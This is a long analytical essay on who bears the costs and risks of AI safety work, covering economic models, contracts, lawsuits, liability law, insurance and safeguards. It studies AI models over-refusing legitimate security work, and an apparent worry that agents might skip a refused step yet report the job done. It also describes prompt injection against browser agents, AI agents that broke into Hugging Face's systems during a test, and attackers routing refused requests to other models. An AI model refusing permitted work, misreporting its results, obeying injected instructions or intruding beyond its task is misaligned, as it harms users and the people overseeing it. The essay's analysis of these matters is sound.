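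With enough firms, it is efficient for the developer to do much of the safety work, but it may still do too little. Suppose extra training costs the developer $6 million and saves the firms a total of $10 million. Together, the developer and the firms would gain $4 million. But if negotiations give the developer half of what the firms save, it recovers only $5 million and doesn't do the training. The firms would gain by sharing the cost, but each negotiates its fee separately.

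Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Very strong competition can still reduce the total level of safety, because firms then earn less and gain less from preventing accidents.

A legal minimum on the firms can raise total safety and doesn't reduce it. If total safety is already 10, with 4 from the developer and 6 from the firms, a minimum of 9 changes nothing. If the minimum is 12 and the developer still provides 4, the firms raise their contribution to 8. Tsoy showed that the developer never responds by investing less, and sometimes invests more. A minimum on the developer doesn't reduce total safety either, though a very strict rule on either side could make the model unprofitable to supply or use.

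Tsoy also considered making the developer legally responsible for accidents. Suppose each firm negotiates its safety work together with its fee, and the law only moves some of the existing costs from the firms to the developer. The developer then charges higher fees, and everyone's investments and profits stay the same. Such a law would transfer losses without changing the risk, although existing law may not work exactly this way.

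### Why the two models give opposite answers

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost formula and to the fact that they don't model downstream competition and bargaining directly. The most important difference is probably what the companies bargain over and when. In the game with one specialist, the companies split revenue in proportions fixed before the developer invests, so the specialist alone pays for any extra work the developer leaves it. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the developer has invested, and the fee depends on how much the firm expects to have left after its own safety costs. A developer that does less safety work therefore leaves the firms with higher costs and collects lower fees.

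In the worked case, the minimum no longer backfires if only the bargain changes. Suppose the developer invests first and the companies then agree on a flat fee that gives each of them half of the revenue left after the specialist's costs. The specialist now collects the full 4 for each unit it adds, so it adds 2 instead of 1. The developer adds 1, final safety is 3, and the developer earns 3. A minimum of 2.8 for the specialist then changes nothing. If the developer added no safety, the specialist would have to spend 2.8² = 7.84, and the developer's half of the remainder would be only 1.68, less than the 3 it earns by investing. Costs still rise with the square of the effort and there is still only one specialist, so neither feature is enough to cause backfiring.

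Whether a weak rule would backfire in practice therefore depends partly on contracts. A large bank may be able to demand a lower fee if a model needs a lot of extra safety work. Unless it can switch to another developer, a small software company that pays a published price probably cannot, so its position is closer to the specialist's. Neither main model includes rival developers, though Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding them would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety.

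Tsoy's more reassuring result is also narrower than it may seem. He excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grow. His main measure of welfare adds the companies' profits to what customers gain from their purchases, but omits the harm that accidents do to those customers. When he adds that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety can go up or down, because safer models cause less harm per sale but also reduce costs and increase sales, which creates more occasions for an accident. The calculation leaves out people outside the purchase, such as the neighbour. The level of 10 suits the firms, and the best level for everyone could be much higher.

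### What downstream firms do in practice

The two models predict different outcomes when a developer makes its AI model safer and no law applies. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist adds as much safety as before, so the product becomes safer. In Tsoy's model, firms cut their own contribution by as much as the developer added, so the product's safety doesn't change. Researchers could test these predictions using records of what downstream firms spend on testing before and after they receive a safer model.

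The available surveys don't measure how model developers and the firms that build on them divide safety work. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries by the professional association IAPP and the software company Credo AI. About 77% of the organizations were working on AI governance, meaning policies and oversight for their use of AI. Roughly half the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. The essay infers that paperwork is spreading faster than technical safety skills. That is plausible, but the departments people work in don't show how much testing anyone does.

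The essay also cites a 2026 survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services. Of the organizations using AI agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or gone back to an earlier version. The figure was 81% among those with the most developed governance. The writer takes this as a sign that better-prepared organizations notice more failures, but it could also mean that organizations with more ambitious systems have both more governance and more failures. Either way, many downstream firms evidently have to deal with problems after release. The survey does not establish whether a developer could have prevented these problems or how much the firms spent.

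### Whether developers' spending makes others worse off

In both models, when a developer spends more on safety and no law applies, the finished product becomes safer or stays as safe as it was, and the downstream firms gain. Neither model therefore supports the premise that developers' safety spending raises risks or costs for others. The harm comes when a developer spends less. When the developer in the worked case withdraws, the specialist's profit falls from 3 to 0.36 and users get a product with a safety of 1.8 instead of 2. The criticism that developers leave too much work to downstream firms is a complaint that they spend too little on safety.

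Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society because everyone has to learn, for example, that a realistic video may be fake. They think developers should bear some of that burden. But it comes from the release of the models, and people would face it even if developers spent nothing on safety.

Developers' spending may still help outsiders less than its size suggests. In Tsoy's example, the developer's increase from 4 to 7 units leaves the total at 10, so users and third parties are no safer. The firms save money, and the developer collects some of that saving in fees. Displacement is zero, but a developer that advertised the extra 3 units as a gain for the public would mislead people.

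A developer's safety spending could shift risk onto users if downstream firms overestimate how safe its model is. Both theoretical models assume that firms know the true level. Suppose the developer raises its safety contribution from 4 to 7, but a firm believes it has reached 9 and cuts its own from 6 to 1. Total safety falls from 10 to 8, so the developer's spending has increased the risk to the firm's users. The same could happen if a medical software company mistook general training against offensive answers for protection against wrong doses.

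The factory-gate essay gives some reason to worry that firms cut their own testing too much when a developer announces a safer model. It lists the comforting assumption that a developer or vendor "has it handled" among the reasons why many organizations have made nobody responsible for AI safety. This is a practitioner's impression, and it doesn't establish that firms cut their testing after such announcements, or that they cut it by too much. Researchers would have to compare how often the finished products fail before and after the change, as well as hours of testing, because a firm with a safer model should need fewer hours.

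## Which harms and losses are left with users

When neither the developer nor the downstream firm catches a fault, a user or third party suffers the harm. Contracts, courts and insurers then determine who pays. Developers' most formal safety policies deal mainly with rare disasters, and their contracts leave many everyday losses with users. But this supports the critics' charge only if developers' safety spending causes users and third parties to bear these harms and losses.

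### What the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's entry for malware is counted. Eight cover AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. Google DeepMind and Nvidia also include manipulation, and Nvidia and Cohere include unlawful discrimination. None of the twelve companies' entries mentions bad medical or legal advice, emotional dependence, self-harm, fraud or an agent's ordinary mistakes. The comparison uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

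The frameworks leave out everyday harms mostly because they address very large-scale harm. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, they would not meet that definition because they were not a single incident.

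Developers deal with these harms through other policies and product safeguards, so a harm outside the framework isn't necessarily neglected, but it has no published threshold for halting a model's release or development. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. A developer may train its model to be careful about medication, but its framework doesn't specify a rate of dangerous medical advice at which the developer would withhold the model.

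At worst, then, the narrow scope of the frameworks is neglect. A test for weapons knowledge doesn't make a chatbot's medical advice any worse.

### Who would suffer from the covered harms

The frameworks fit poorly with the critics' first premise, that safety money goes mainly to risks that would hurt the developers themselves. Most people killed in an engineered pandemic would never have paid the developer anything, whereas many of the users who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice are paying customers. A company that cared only about its own sales and lawsuits might be expected to write its strictest policy about harm to those users.

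As critics can point out, even selfish owners would pay to prevent a pandemic traced to their company's model, because it would destroy the company. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. Its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and they would have no financial reason to try harder if the cost rose to $50 trillion. Self-interest can therefore explain some spending to prevent catastrophes, but usually less than the public would want. It is impossible to tell whether developers spend more than self-interest would explain without seeing their budgets.

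A lawsuit over an epilepsy patient's death better supports the premise. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal, over about 25 days, from 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine and told her not to mention it to a doctor. Their lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The difference looks self-serving because copyright owners are formidable opponents in court.

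Another explanation for the ranking is that refusing to reproduce a novel makes little difference to most users, whereas a firm ban on medication advice would affect many of the more than 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health every week. The ranking also doesn't show how much money went into either rule. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

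### What the contracts do

Under OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, users had to check outputs for accuracy and could not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. The terms limited OpenAI's total liability to what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, or $100 if that was more. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also had a $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Where the law upheld these caps, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however large the loss. Many legal systems refuse to enforce such caps for death or injury. A cap also cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, such as the neighbour in the earlier example, who was falsely described in a chatbot's letter as having a criminal record.

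OpenAI and Anthropic both promise, with exceptions, to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and to pay the resulting damages. Consumers don't get this protection. The promise moves a loss from the customer to the developer, which is sensible because only the developer knows what it trained the model on. It doesn't cover libel or harm from a wrong dose.

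OpenAI's 2023 business terms could shift losses from OpenAI to its customers, because they required customers to cover claims by outsiders that related to the customers' applications. If the neighbour had sued OpenAI over the letter, the software company that sold it might have had to pay OpenAI's lawyers as well as any damages.

These clauses transfer losses. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 also transfers work. It requires a firm that uses Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the advice first, and to disclose that it uses AI. The rule changes who is to blame for harm and, if firms follow it, also makes harm less likely.

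Terms of use can also affect whether and where people may sue. OpenAI argued in a privacy case that the plaintiff's consent to its terms barred all her claims, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that St. Clair, a political commentator, sued in New York, alleging that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of her. xAI then sued her, claiming that she broke its terms by suing in New York, and a Texas federal judge refused in October 2026 to dismiss xAI's case. People can be bound by terms they accepted as users long before they were harmed in some other way.

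### When moving a loss changes the danger

A well-known argument in American product liability law is that responsibility should fall wherever it most effectively reduces the danger. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this argument in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that he thought manufacturers could anticipate hazards that the public could not, and could insure against the injuries that remained.

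Suppose a model sometimes states the wrong drug dose, and these errors cause $10 million of harm a year through the products of 100 medical software companies. The developer could fix the fault for $2 million. Each software company could build its own check for $500,000, or $50 million in all. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend the $2 million to avoid losing $10 million a year. If its contracts make the software companies pay instead, each expects to lose $100,000 a year. A company that looks only a year or two ahead will not spend $500,000 to prevent that, so patients will continue to get wrong doses.

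The answer changes if the fault is that one company's software leaves out the patient's weight when it passes the question to the model. That company could fix the fault for a few thousand dollars, while the developer has no way of knowing that a weight is missing. Making the developer pay would give the software company less reason to look for such faults.

Shifting losses makes harm less likely when they fall on someone who can prevent it cheaply, and more likely when they fall on someone who cannot see inside the model. Bargaining can cancel this effect. In Tsoy's model, for example, moving legal responsibility between developers and firms changed nothing, because their fees adjusted. But consumers accept standard terms without negotiating, and third parties have no contract to negotiate.

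Under the definition used earlier, a contract that causes more wrong doses counts as displacement, because it lowers the developer's risk and raises the patients'. But it doesn't prove the critics' second premise, that safety spending raises risks or costs for others, because a developer that spent nothing on safety could write the same contract.

### Agents that act on web pages

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms and sending emails from the user's accounts. A web page can contain instructions, sometimes invisible to people, for the agent to do something else, such as forward the user's messages to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model processes the page and the user's request as one stream of text and may fail to distinguish the user's instructions from those on the page.

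Writing about the agent in its Atlas browser in December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time in tests without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model against a different set of attacks, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

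OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it didn't need, to give it narrow instructions and to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email. Some of this is reasonable to ask of users, since only they know whether a task requires access to a bank account, and they can easily withhold the password. But users are poorly placed to watch for hidden text, because they can't see it and would lose most of the benefit of an agent if they read every page alongside it.

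Anthropic's safeguards lowered the danger to users in its tests, so spending on them did not shift risk. The remaining danger comes from releasing the agent. The safeguards would shift risk onto users only if they led users to relax too much. For example, if attentive users catch half of all attacks, an attack success rate of 11.2% means that 5.6% of attacks harm them. If the developer cut the rate to 6% and users then stopped watching, 6% of attacks would harm them, slightly more than before. Measuring this effect would require records of how people behave with safer agents, because a test that attacks the agent alone leaves out the person watching it.

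### What courts have decided

Courts have begun to decide who can be sued over chatbots, but they have said much less about who must pay. The first important American ruling concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. A mother sued, saying that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming addicted to it. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge let most of her claims proceed, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports, and held that the app could count as a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury tested the claims.

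OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 the San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate a group of them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve in the group, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The order was procedural, and the cases were to wait until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Later suits include one over the overdose of a college student who had asked ChatGPT about mixing drugs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described it as an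 open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. The company's terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

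No ruling on the misuse defence is known. If the defence succeeds, families will bear the loss whenever a user in crisis breaks a rule against self-harm, even though such users are among the people least likely to be deterred by one. OpenAI, by contrast, had access to the whole conversation. The hundred warnings could help either side, since they show that OpenAI had a working safeguard but also that its system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

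Third parties have sued too. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and should have told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI knew about the account only because it had paid for monitoring. If courts punish developers for failing to act on what they find, but not for failing to look, cautious lawyers might advise them to monitor less. That would be a reason for courts to treat a lack of monitoring as carelessness as well.

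*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Even if a court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, OpenAI may still have to defend itself against negligence claims. A California state court held that social media platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs continue with a negligence claim. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that the companies were careless, which is harder without access to the companies' records.

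Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though the product's design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). If parents supervised their children less because of that marketing, the children could be worse off than if OpenAI had said nothing about safety. The marketing would then have shifted risk onto users, though the safeguards themselves might still have helped.

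### California's new laws

California's AB 316 now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (DLA Piper, 2025). They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that the victim was partly at fault, so a defence like OpenAI's in the Raine case is still possible. The law also applies to downstream firms. The company that sold the tenant's letter could not excuse itself by saying that the model had invented the criminal record on its own.

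A second law, SB 813, was at first much more favourable to developers. The 2025 version described by Pillsbury, a law firm, would have given developers a defence against certain civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. It would have shifted losses from developers to victims in exchange for safety work. This might have reduced harm if certification was demanding, or increased it if developers could buy a lenient certificate and then take less care.

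The version the governor signed in September 2026 has no such shield. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, but the court can still find against the developer. The law doesn't require audits. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until the start of 2028 to decide how to choose the approved auditors. Developers may pay those auditors market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

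### What changes in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which would settle in Europe a question that OpenAI is contesting in Florida. People can claim for death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm even if they were not the customer, and no contract can exclude or cap that liability. The developer of a defective model can be liable along with a firm that sells a product containing it. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

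These rules move losses towards the companies best able to inspect the model, so they should also make some harms less likely. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so the neighbour would probably have to rely on national libel law. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. Courts will therefore have to decide whether a developer is liable for bad medical advice, which the developer could call information and the patient could call the result of defective software.

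The EU's AI Act more directly addresses the problem of firms that cannot see inside the model. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give downstream firms documentation of what the models can and cannot do, though developers may protect trade secrets and some open-source models are exempt. A medical software company that learns nobody tested the model on doses is less likely to cut its own testing too much. However, the documents may not be detailed enough to have that effect.

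### What insurers leave out

Part of Traynor's argument was that a manufacturer could buy insurance, add the cost to its prices and so spread one victim's loss over all its customers. Some insurers are now reluctant to provide such insurance for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professional firms.

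An exclusion shifts losses from the insurer to the insured business. A frontier developer may be rich enough to absorb them. If the small company behind the tenant's letter had such an exclusion and lost a large libel case, it might go bankrupt and leave the neighbour unable to collect damages. The exclusion could also affect how safe the product is. A business that must pay its own losses has more reason to test its product, but only up to the amount it has to lose, and the exclusion removes the insurer's reason to inspect the product before setting a price.

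## What blocking requests does to legitimate users and to attackers

A filter that stops criminals also stops some honest users, like the hospital laboratory in the earlier example, so a safeguard can burden people even when the AI system does no harm. A legitimate request that a safeguard blocks is called a false refusal. False refusals are enough to satisfy the critics' second premise, but it is much harder to estimate how much harm they do, and how much misuse the filters prevent when a blocked attacker can try another model.

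### Why an accurate filter refuses many honest people

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it stops 90 malicious requests and refuses 9,999 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests come from attackers, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

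This happens because attacks are rare. Half of the blocked requests would be malicious only if the filter wrongly blocked no more than about one legitimate request in 11,000.

The filter may still be worth having. It refuses about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. If a false refusal costs the user $5 in lost time, those refusals cost about $555, and the filter does more good than harm if the average malicious request would have done more damage than that. Requests for help with a biological weapon probably meet this threshold, even if very few would ever lead to an attack, but requests for insulting limericks don't. The threshold rises if attackers go elsewhere. At a displacement rate of 80%, the filter prevents only a fifth as much harm, so the threshold is about $2,775.

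An average cost of $5 and an average error rate of 1% can both hide wide variation. Suppose 10,000 of the legitimate requests come from people who defend computer networks, and the filter blocks half of those requests because they cover the same topics as attackers' requests. If the filter blocked just 0.5% of all other legitimate requests, a developer that tracked only the overall error rate would still see 1%.

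Fraud is similarly difficult to filter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. A filter that reacted to the text of a scam would therefore often block the intended victim. OpenAI also describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or criminal depending on context. It looks for patterns in an account's behavior instead of judging each exchange alone. That helps the company decide whom to ban, but a filter that has to act before the model answers may have only one request to judge.

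### What the models refused at a defence competition

Outsiders can rarely measure false refusals, because they don't know what users intended. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, avoided this problem by using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams in the United States defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organizers permit everything the students are trying to do, so every refusal is a false one. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer from one of three models released in 2024.

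| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("safety-focused") | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o ("general frontier") | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With security vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without security vocabulary | 11.2% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| About assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
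| About responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

The security vocabulary was a list of 11 terms, including "exploit" and "payload", that defenders need to describe what an attacker has done. But the models were probably reacting to more than these words. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the listed terms and any claim to be authorized scored 0.572, while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, and a defender's question about an attack will resemble an attacker's even if it is worded politely.

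Students who said they were authorized or taking part in a competition were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Another test, using reworded versions of the same requests, suggested that the claim itself made the models more likely to refuse. Some caution is reasonable, since attackers make the same claim and a model can't check it, but it means honest defenders can't prove who they are within the conversation.

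The exact rates are uncertain. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially harmful", so it could count a full answer that came with a warning. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they found refusals in 35%, while the program counted refusals in 50%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. That correction is a guess, because the program's 50% is about four times its rate for the full set. Such a large difference would be very unlikely if the 200 answers were a random sample, as Campbell and colleagues describe them.

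Some of the subgroups are also tiny. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a term from the list, and that only about ten of those also claimed authorization. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both, therefore comes from about five refusals.

Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, so we don't know what the students lost because of refusals. A student who met a refusal could rephrase the question, look the answer up or ask a teammate. An AI agent working alone overnight has fewer options, and Campbell and colleagues worry that it might skip the refused step and still report the job as done. The concern is plausible, but they didn't test any agents.

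### The refusals during the Hugging Face intrusion

A real emergency in July 2026 showed that newer models also refuse defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, in a test that went wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's staff wanted to use AI models to work out from the log what had happened.

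Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial frontier models, which the company doesn't name. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own computers, so the passwords and keys in the log never left the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

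The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm, then, although the company doesn't say how much time it lost on the first attempt. It was unusually well equipped to cope, with staff who knew the open-weight models and computers that could run a large one. A town council with two IT workers might have neither. The critics' third premise, that the people who bear the added risk lack the means to cope with it, fits the council much better than it fits Hugging Face.

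Defenders also risk having their accounts flagged, as well as their requests refused. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that nobody can risk having an account flagged in the middle of an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in making closed ones look unreliable. Hugging Face was more restrained in its own write-up, which says that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

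Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one for a routine scan. The Reuters journalists Soni and Singh report that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. A count of refusals would miss those cases because the user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model.

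The developers may not have been free to offer Hugging Face an unfiltered model. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop the distribution of Fable 5 after hearing that someone had got past its cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about that model's safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* goes further and says the administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of release. If that condition applied to the unnamed models, the alternative to a filtered model may have been no model at all, and Hugging Face would have been no better off. But a more precise filter might also have satisfied the government, and it would have helped Hugging Face.

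### Verified access and the people outside it

Developers' main remedy is to check who users are before an emergency. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that restrictions have "created friction for good-faith work". Its programme gives people who verify their identity more freedom to do security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. They must still follow the usage rules, and security teams that need even more permissive models can ask for an invitation.

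OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model can also take apart a finished program, without its source code, to check whether it is malicious.

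In the earlier example, the filter blocked 5,000 of the defenders' 10,000 requests. If verification exempted nine-tenths of those requests, it would prevent 4,500 false refusals and cut the total from 9,999 to 5,499. The filter would still stop the same 90 malicious requests, provided that no attacker obtained verification. A small exemption can prevent this many false refusals because about half of them fell on the defenders.

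But verification helps only applicants the developer has accepted. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme after the intrusion, more than five months after the programme launched (OpenAI, 2026). Earlier admission would have solved the problem only if the models that refused were OpenAI's, since OpenAI's approval doesn't bind other developers. A company that uses three developers' models may need approval from all three before an emergency occurs.

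People who only occasionally do security work are the most likely to remain outside access programmes for vetted defenders. An office manager who finds strange software on the accounts computer is defending a network, but she has no professional record to show and no reason to have enrolled. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This rule is sensible for containing misuse, but it favours organizations that can easily document their trustworthiness.

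People disagree about whether this is good enough. Soni and Singh quote Delangue as writing that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models without restrictions. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told them that developers should keep the safeguards but change who gets which capabilities. Delangue's proposal would end false refusals for the office manager, but it would also remove the filter for every attacker, so its merits depend on how much misuse the filter prevents.

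Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. An organization whose verified account gives it special access therefore becomes a more attractive target and needs stronger security.

Biology may move in the same direction. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict many biological questions with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Its older filters had largely failed to impede two research projects on venoms and toxins, because much of the work looked like drug development and may have been. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell a user's intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It does not estimate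 how many ordinary biologists the stricter safeguards now refuse.

### Attackers who change model

There is good evidence that attackers use more than one developer's models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding this among the people it banned. One group that used ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and malicious software had also asked the chatbot about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In 2024 OpenAI shut down a covert propaganda operation it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed an operation on its own platform, which OpenAI recognized as the work of the same actor.

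Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the clearest account of requests moving to another model after a refusal. One of Anthropic's filters had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the research continued to advance.

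Bans came too late in some other cases. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude further but didn't disable the system. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude, before Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

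Other operations used several models at once from the start. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, posing as invented people, talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another developer's model suggested replies for the real people the company mixed in with the invented ones, and a third model made the pictures. When one developer bans such a customer, the customer has to replace that developer's model but can keep the rest of the business running.

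Some attackers stay with the same model but use somebody else's account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers. The customer then pays for the computing, and the attack appears under the customer's name. If bans on attackers' own accounts drive them to theft, the bans shift a cost onto paying customers. But stolen access is free and hides the attacker's identity, so criminals would want it even if nobody banned them, and Anthropic's report doesn't show how much of the theft results from bans.

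### Why a developer sees only its own part

A developer that bans an attacker usually cannot tell what he does next, because his requests stop whether he gives up or moves to another developer. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group that asked about DeepSeek ever used it, and Anthropic says it can no longer observe a propaganda operation once the operation goes live. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model may leave no record with any AI company.

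Developers can trace some misuse across platforms by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning offender on its platform, which led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. OpenAI connected A2Z to the later operation only because Anthropic had published enough detail. These exchanges show that people move between platforms, but not what proportion do, because companies investigate and publish striking cases. Anthropic calls its examples "the most notable and novel" activity it has found, not typical misuse.

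### Whether switching makes safeguards pointless

Critics of safeguards often argue that blocking attackers achieves little because they can switch to another model. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". He is right that defenders are at a disadvantage whenever they obey restrictions that attackers avoid. The size of that disadvantage depends on how often blocked attackers switch models, which nobody appears to have measured for AI misuse.

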